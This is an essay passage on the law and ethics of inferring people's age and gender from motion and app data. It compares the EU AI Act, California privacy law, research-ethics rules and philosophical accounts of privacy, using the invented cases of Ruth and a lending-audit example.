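The EU's AI Act regulates systems that sort people into categories by their biometric data. It defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Gait seems to fit this definition, and typing rhythm and swipes probably do too. A list of apps probably does not, since it describes what someone owns or uses. Two models that predict the same attribute may therefore face different rules if they use different data.

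Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned the use of biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The list doesn't include gender or age, so the ban doesn't cover a step counter that infers them from the way a person walks, though it would cover a model that inferred ethnicity from the same data.

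The Act also defines a category of "high-risk" systems, which are not banned but which companies must document, test and place under human oversight. Annex III includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes" in this category. Gender and age are protected attributes in the ordinary sense, because EU law forbids discrimination based on either. But recital 54 describes the same category by referring to Article 9 of the GDPR, which includes neither. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret a law, so it is unclear whether a gender classifier based on gait is high-risk. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

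Age checks raise the same question. If gender and age count as protected attributes, a system like A-GE, which uses motion readings, could be high-risk in the EU. YouTube's model uses viewing history, so it would not be a biometric system.

### Inferences as personal information in California

California's Consumer Privacy Act is more explicit about inferences than the GDPR. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a company draws from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or abilities. If the step-counting company were large enough for the law to apply, a gender prediction in a Californian's advertising profile would count as personal information.

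In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general said that when a consumer asks what a company knows about her, the company must include the inferences it has made itself, even those based on public records. It does not have to reveal trade secrets, such as the model that produced the inferences. A user could therefore find out that the company has labelled her "male", but not that it did so because of her long stride.

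Her other rights are weaker. She can tell the company to stop selling the prediction, but for adults the law generally allows the sale until they object. Her right to deletion covers information the company collected "from" her, and it is doubtful whether a prediction qualifies. Another law, the Delete Act, requires data brokers from August 2026 to act on deletion requests that residents send through a single state website.

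California also limits secondary use. A company needs consent to use data for a new purpose unless that purpose is compatible with the context in which it collected the data. Under the state's regulations, compatibility depends partly on what consumers reasonably expect. Few people would expect a step counter to sell guesses about their gender, but a company might argue that everyone expects free apps to carry targeted advertising. The regulations don't specify which of these two descriptions of the purpose to use.

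### Research ethics review of reused data

University ethics boards protect the people researchers study, but they often do not review research on data that someone else has already collected. In the United States, federally funded research with people falls under a regulation called the Common Rule. It protects a living person if researchers interact with the person, or if they obtain, use or generate private information that identifies the person. Researchers who download a dataset without names do neither, so legally they are not studying human subjects. Even research on identifiable data is exempt from full review if the data are publicly available.

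Ali used two datasets, one recorded in person from 29 people and one already public, covering about as many strangers. Review boards normally review work like the in-person recording. The Common Rule probably wouldn't have required review for applying a model to the public dataset, although that was the step where Ali tried to obtain information the volunteers hadn't given.

The exemption is based on the idea that reusing public or anonymous data adds little risk. Metcalf and Crawford criticised this idea in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (2016), arguing that the risk also depends on what researchers do with the data. Inference supports their argument, because researchers may add guesses about each volunteer's age, gender and health to a dataset that contained only acceleration, and each added attribute makes it easier to work out who the volunteer is.

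Even compulsory review would miss some risks. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a risk of the research. A board could ask whether participants' recordings are secure, but it would normally not consider what a company might later do to millions of other people with the published model. Most companies' own research falls outside the rule because it has no federal funding.

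Researchers can also ask participants for **broad consent** to studies that haven't been designed yet. The Common Rule allows this for identifiable data if the consent form describes the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the later study to be included. Researchers must also tell participants how long the data may be kept and used, and that they may not hear about particular studies. If someone refuses, a review board can't later waive consent for storing or reusing that person's identifiable data. In the EU, recital 33 of the GDPR similarly lets people consent to "certain areas of scientific research" when researchers can't yet specify the exact purpose.

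A volunteer who agreed to "research on recognising physical activity" has therefore probably allowed her data to be used to develop a better step counter, even by a different university. It is less clear that she agreed to have her gender predicted. That would be easier to justify if the aim were to make activity recognition work equally well for men and women than to show advertisers what they could infer. Her consent would not cover selling the predictions, because that is not research.

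## Whether drawing the inference can itself wrong a person

Suppose the German step-counting company never sells a prediction. It lawfully holds the motion readings of a user, Ruth, and runs them through a model, which correctly labels her a woman of about 60. The company stores the label in a database where nobody looks at it, and nothing in the app changes.

Ruth could have a complaint even though she has lost nothing. Someone who reads a friend's diary and puts it back unnoticed wrongs the friend without doing any damage. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether labelling Ruth is like reading her diary or more like noticing her grey hair on a bus. The answer may also change if the label is false, the company sells it, or an insurer uses it to charge her more for travel cover.

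### Whether Ruth gave up her right to privacy

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *The Right to Privacy* (1975) that people can violate someone's privacy by looking or listening, but not simply by knowing something. She also thought people can waive their right to privacy by accident, for example by leaving a private picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it. On this view, Ruth handed over both her readings and whatever anyone can work out from them.

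Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reject the idea of an accidental waiver. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People waive a right only if they intend to.
2. A person can intend to disclose one fact without realising that it reveals another.
3. She has then waived her right over the fact she meant to disclose, but not over the fact it reveals.
4. Others therefore have a duty not to work out or spread the hidden fact if they have reason to think she wants to keep it private.

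Rumbold and Wilson imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to promote medical research, not knowing that it reveals a rare disorder. A researcher spots the disorder and tells the newspapers. They think he wrongs her, even though she published the data herself. They think he would do nothing wrong by reporting the colour of her eyes, because he has no reason to think she wants to hide it. They also mention a neighbour who is given a key to water the garden and uses it to swim in the pool. Ruth's case is similar, since she supplied her readings so that the company could count her steps.

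The same issue arose in practice in 2014, when Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched Radar. The app scanned public Twitter posts for signs of distress and alerted subscribers to posts from accounts they followed, without telling the people who wrote them. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the posts were public. After protests, it withdrew Radar within nine days. Rumbold and Wilson consider a search for suicidal thoughts a violation of privacy, but they would accept a search for flu among people who are already tweeting about their symptoms.

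By this test, the company has probably not wronged Ruth by inferring her gender, which most people reveal in public every day. The answer is less clear for her age. If she left the age field in the app empty, the company has some reason to think she wanted to keep it private. It would have far more reason if the model had found a tremor that suggested Parkinson's disease. Rumbold and Wilson think other moral considerations can outweigh a right to privacy, so even then the inference might be justified overall. A detective, for instance, may look into a suspect's private life.

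Mainz (2022) defends the opposite view in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*. Under his Inference Principle, anyone who has obtained information legitimately may draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. The reasoning resembles Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. In one of Mainz's examples, Jones boasts about his pickup truck to his neighbour Tim. Tim trains a model on public data and finds that owners of that truck are very likely to vote Republican. Jones wanted to keep his vote secret, but Mainz thinks Tim did nothing illegitimate at any step.

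He also argues that Rumbold and Wilson ask too much of people. If Tim already knows about the correlation and knows he won't be able to help drawing the conclusion, he would seem to have a duty to put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking about his truck, even though Jones wants him to listen. Rumbold and Wilson accept a similar result. They say Sherlock Holmes would infringe Annabel's right if he met her at a party and deliberately worked out her disorder from her stories, even if he told nobody. Mainz thinks this comes too close to treating a thought as a violation of someone's rights.

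The objection is much stronger for neighbours than for companies. Tim may be unable to avoid a thought, but a company can easily avoid running a model, since that requires it to collect labels, train the model and apply it to Ruth's readings. A duty not to do this would not restrict what anyone thinks.

The Inference Principle also depends on what counts as obtaining information "legitimately". Mainz suggests that a person who asks for information to draw an unwelcome conclusion from it, knowing that the other person doesn't see the connection, may have obtained it by deception. The principle would then not apply. On this view, the company would be in the wrong if it launched the step counter to predict age, but not if it had the idea a year later. Ruth has no way to find out which happened, and the label is the same in both cases.

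Mainz considers the case of someone who uses an X-ray device to read papers in a private safe. If a statistical model could reveal the same contents just as reliably, it is hard to see why only the X-ray should be objectionable. Mainz answers that the information behind a statistical inference can be obtained legitimately. But this answer will convince only those who already accept that an inference is legitimate if it is drawn from legitimately obtained information.

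False inferences are a problem for both sides of the debate. If Ruth is really 45, the company has not discovered anything she was hiding. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone violates her privacy, and he limits his argument to correct inferences. Yet participants in the Priva-See study were much less comfortable with very inaccurate inferences than with accurate ones. Their objection may have more to do with reputation or fair treatment than with privacy.

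### The norms of the context and the reasons for an inference

Helen Nissenbaum judges how information is shared by the norms of the setting, an approach she calls contextual integrity. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise it, the norms depend on the type of information, the roles of the subject, sender and recipient, and the terms on which the information is shared. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to keep it confidential. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the recipient and the terms change even though the information is the same.

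Selling Ruth's label to an insurer would break the norms in the same way. The norms are harder to apply when the company tells nobody, because no information has moved to anyone new. Nissenbaum could say that the type of information has changed, since Ruth supplied movement data and the company now holds an age. But this requires counting the company's own reasoning as a flow of information, which Mainz disputes.

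Norms can also shift. If every fitness app guessed its users' ages for ten years, people might come to expect it. Nissenbaum responds by asking whether a practice serves the purposes of its setting, such as health in medicine. This test works less well for a free app, because its users want to count steps and its owner wants to sell advertising.

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that a practice isn't justified just because users have come to expect it. They also argue that European data-protection law gives people some control over the data that go into a model but much less over the conclusions drawn from them. Those conclusions can affect a person's reputation and opportunities. People who can't predict how companies will see them may also start to censor their own behaviour.

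Their remedy is a new legal right. Before a company used a "high-risk" inference on a large scale, it would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable

The person could then contest the result. If a company wrongly inferred that someone rented her home, she could prove that she owned it and expect a correction. But she couldn't disprove a prediction that she would default on a loan within five years. She could offer more information, but the company would not have to change the prediction.

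A German law on credit scoring, since replaced, is a partial precedent. It required scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and it did not allow scores based only on a person's address.

Wachter and Mittelstadt call an inference high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or if it is hard to verify and the company uses it for an important decision. They suggest that either condition should be enough, but leave this open. Ruth's unused label would probably meet neither. Even the insurer might not have to justify its inference about her age, because a birth certificate can verify it. A prediction that she will fall ill on holiday would more clearly count as high-risk, since nobody can check it in advance.

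Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal also leaves open which inferences are acceptable. They suggest outside review so that companies do not decide this alone, but a reviewer would still need some other theory to decide whether it is acceptable to guess a person's age from her walk.

### Predictions made from other people's data

Mühlhoff (2023) argues in *Predictive privacy* that even a reasonable inference can violate privacy. He defines a violation as predicting personal information about someone without her knowledge or against her will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction doesn't have to be correct, and nobody has to have acted on it. Ruth's label would therefore count as a violation even if she were 45 and nobody had read it in the database, provided that the company could use it to treat her differently.

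Part of Mühlhoff's argument concerns what he calls the prediction gap. Statistics can show that smokers get cancer more often than other people, but treating Alice as a future cancer patient because she smokes is a bet on a single case. The invented model in the first section gave Marta a 69% probability of being under 35. A company that files her as "under 35" makes the same kind of bet and ignores the 31% probability that she is 35 or older. Mühlhoff holds that better accuracy does not make it legitimate to treat people differently because of a prediction.

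This seems too strong. Doctors make the same kind of bet when they offer lung screening to smokers, and few patients would want them to stop. A company could also store the 69% itself, and then it would not be betting on anything until it acted. And since almost any prediction could lead to unequal treatment, few would count as harmless under the definition. Mühlhoff does accept, though, that prediction has socially beneficial uses.

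His argument about where the model comes from is more persuasive. Like Barocas and Nissenbaum, he points out that when some people disclose an attribute, a company can predict it for others who withheld it, even if the training data contain no names. Mühlhoff concludes that society should control who may build predictive models, before anyone applies them to Ruth. He would extend this control to anonymous training data, which the GDPR does not cover. He also defines predictive privacy a second way, as protection of the whole community against the power of large data processors.

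Mainz replies that people draw conclusions about third parties all the time. If all of someone's friends talk openly about their shared politics, others can easily guess hers, and few would say this violates her rights. He sees no difference in principle when Facebook does the same for a large number of people. This is plausible for each separate guess, but Mühlhoff is partly concerned with the power to do things like set insurance prices for ten million people, which a friend guessing one person's politics doesn't have.

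The legal scholar Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, also starts from the way data connect people. She argues that companies mainly want to learn about populations rather than about one particular user. In an earlier version of the article, *Democratic Data*, she criticises reforms that would give individuals more control over their data or pay them for it, because neither kind addresses how data affect relations between people. The volunteers whose walks trained the model have affected how a company can treat Ruth, though they have never met her and gain nothing from it.

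On this account, an inference is unjust if it creates or deepens unequal relations, and democratic institutions should decide which uses of data are worthwhile. A health service might then use readings like Ruth's to plan help for older people at risk of falling, while an insurer might be barred from making the same calculation to set prices. Ruth's own agreement would matter less in both cases. This is an advantage but also a weakness, because a majority could approve inferences that mainly burden a minority. The account is also more useful for judging whether the whole arrangement is fair than for judging whether the company wronged Ruth in particular.

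### Regulating by harm and risk

Many privacy laws give extra protection to certain types of data, such as data about health or religion. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls this a mistake because models can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, which makes practically all personal data sensitive now. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, adds that people can't foresee which harmless-looking data will reveal something sensitive. Solove argues that legal protection should instead depend on the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring data, since the type of data is a poor guide to the danger.

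Under this approach, Ruth's unread label would need little protection beyond reasonable security. Selling it to a shoe shop would create a small risk, but selling the same two facts to someone who compiles lists of older women for fraudsters would create a large one. A false label would matter if it led to a higher price or a refusal, but not much if it led to an advertisement for the wrong shoes.

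Estimating the risk is difficult because it has to be done before anyone knows where the label will end up. If a regulator waits for proof of harm, the proof may come too late, as it did for people whose location data hackers stole from Gravy Analytics. But counting every possible misuse would make nearly every label high-risk. Harm also can't explain why secretly reading a diary is wrong. Solove can accept this because he is proposing what the law should regulate, not giving a complete account of how people can wrong each other.

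### Assigning a gender

A company can be right about Ruth's age whatever she says, because age depends only on when she was born. But if gender depends at least partly on how a person identifies, Ruth's own answer is the best evidence of her gender, and a model trained on other people's answers can at most predict what she would say.

Os Keyes developed this criticism in *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), a review of research on software that recognises gender from photographs and videos. Keyes found that the researchers consistently defined gender in ways that exclude transgender people, typically as one of two fixed values that a computer can read from the body. More training data would not solve this, because the error lies in the definition. The software also puts transgender people at greater risk than others, for example if it controls entry to a building.

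The argument extends easily to models that infer gender from walking, while models that use app data risk making a stereotype the test of someone's gender. The company correctly labelled Ruth a woman, and she may not mind, but it still assigned her a gender from the way she moves when it could have asked her.

Defenders of gender inference can reply that estimates for whole groups help to expose unequal treatment. Suppose a lending app refuses 20% of women and 10% of men, and has equal numbers of each. An auditor doesn't know the applicants' gender but has a model that is right for 80% of women and 80% of men. The refusal rates would be

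people labelled women: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

people labelled men: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six but is still visible. Dividing the six points by 0.6, the difference between 80% and 20%, gives the true gap. The auditor needs only the totals and can delete the individual labels afterwards, so nobody has to address or treat a particular person as a man or a woman.

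The correction assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the refusals. If the lender gives lower scores to people who use apps popular with women, and the auditor's model relies on the same apps, the lender will refuse men with those apps more often and the model will label them as women. The audit would then exaggerate the gap between men's and women's refusal rates.

Such an audit would also miss the people Keyes is most concerned about. Suppose 1% of applicants are non-binary, the app refuses half of them, and the model divides them evenly between its two labels. The refusal rate among people labelled women would rise from 18% to only about 18.3%, which would give the auditor no reason to suspect that the app treats non-binary applicants far worse than anyone else.

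### Inferring compared with asking

For an audit, asking applicants their gender is usually better than inferring it. They have little reason to lie to an independent auditor, and they can give answers other than "man" or "woman". Inferred labels shrink the measured gap to 60% of its true size, so an auditor who uses them needs about 1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many people for the same precision. Inference is useful mainly when the auditor has old records and no way to contact the applicants, or when the people who answer differ too much from those who don't.

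Researchers can often produce statistics with little inference about individuals. A random survey of 1,000 people can estimate the share of women among phone users to within about three percentage points, without predicting anyone else's gender. Local figures are harder to estimate this way. The 856 people surveyed for the wealth map of Rwanda average fewer than 29 for each of the country's 30 districts, and a sample of that size could miss a district's true share by 18 percentage points. Inference can fill such gaps, but only after researchers have surveyed enough people to train the model.

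Inference has a clearer advantage in protecting children, because a child who wants to use a service has a reason to type a false date of birth. But a child who does so has shown that she wants to hide her age. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, the provider would be inferring something it knows she wants to keep private, and would have to argue that her safety justifies this. That argument is stronger when the service could seriously harm her than when the provider only wants to avoid complaints from parents.

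The different positions would allow these uses under different conditions. None of their authors discusses all of them, so the table applies their general arguments:

| Position | Age check to protect children | Audit or statistics that report only totals |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended disclosure | Yes, if safety outweighs the child's wish to hide her age | Unclear, since Rumbold and Wilson leave totals for later work |
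| Inference Principle | Yes, if the service obtained the data legitimately | Yes, on the same condition |
| Contextual integrity | Yes, if it suits the purpose of the service and the result goes no further | Yes, if the labels stay with the auditor or statistician |
| Reasonable inferences | Yes, with reasons given beforehand and a way to contest mistakes if the inference is high-risk | Probably, since nobody makes a decision about an individual |
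| Predictive privacy | Only with the user's knowledge and agreement, and public control of the model | Possibly, with public control of the model |
| Relational account | Yes, if a democratic process approves it | Yes, on the same condition |
| Harm and risk | Yes, with safeguards that match the risk of mistakes and leaks | Yes, with lighter safeguards if the labels are soon deleted |

Asking people openly, and letting them decline, would meet most of these conditions. Mühlhoff would still object if the company used the answers to train a model that infers the same information about people who declined.
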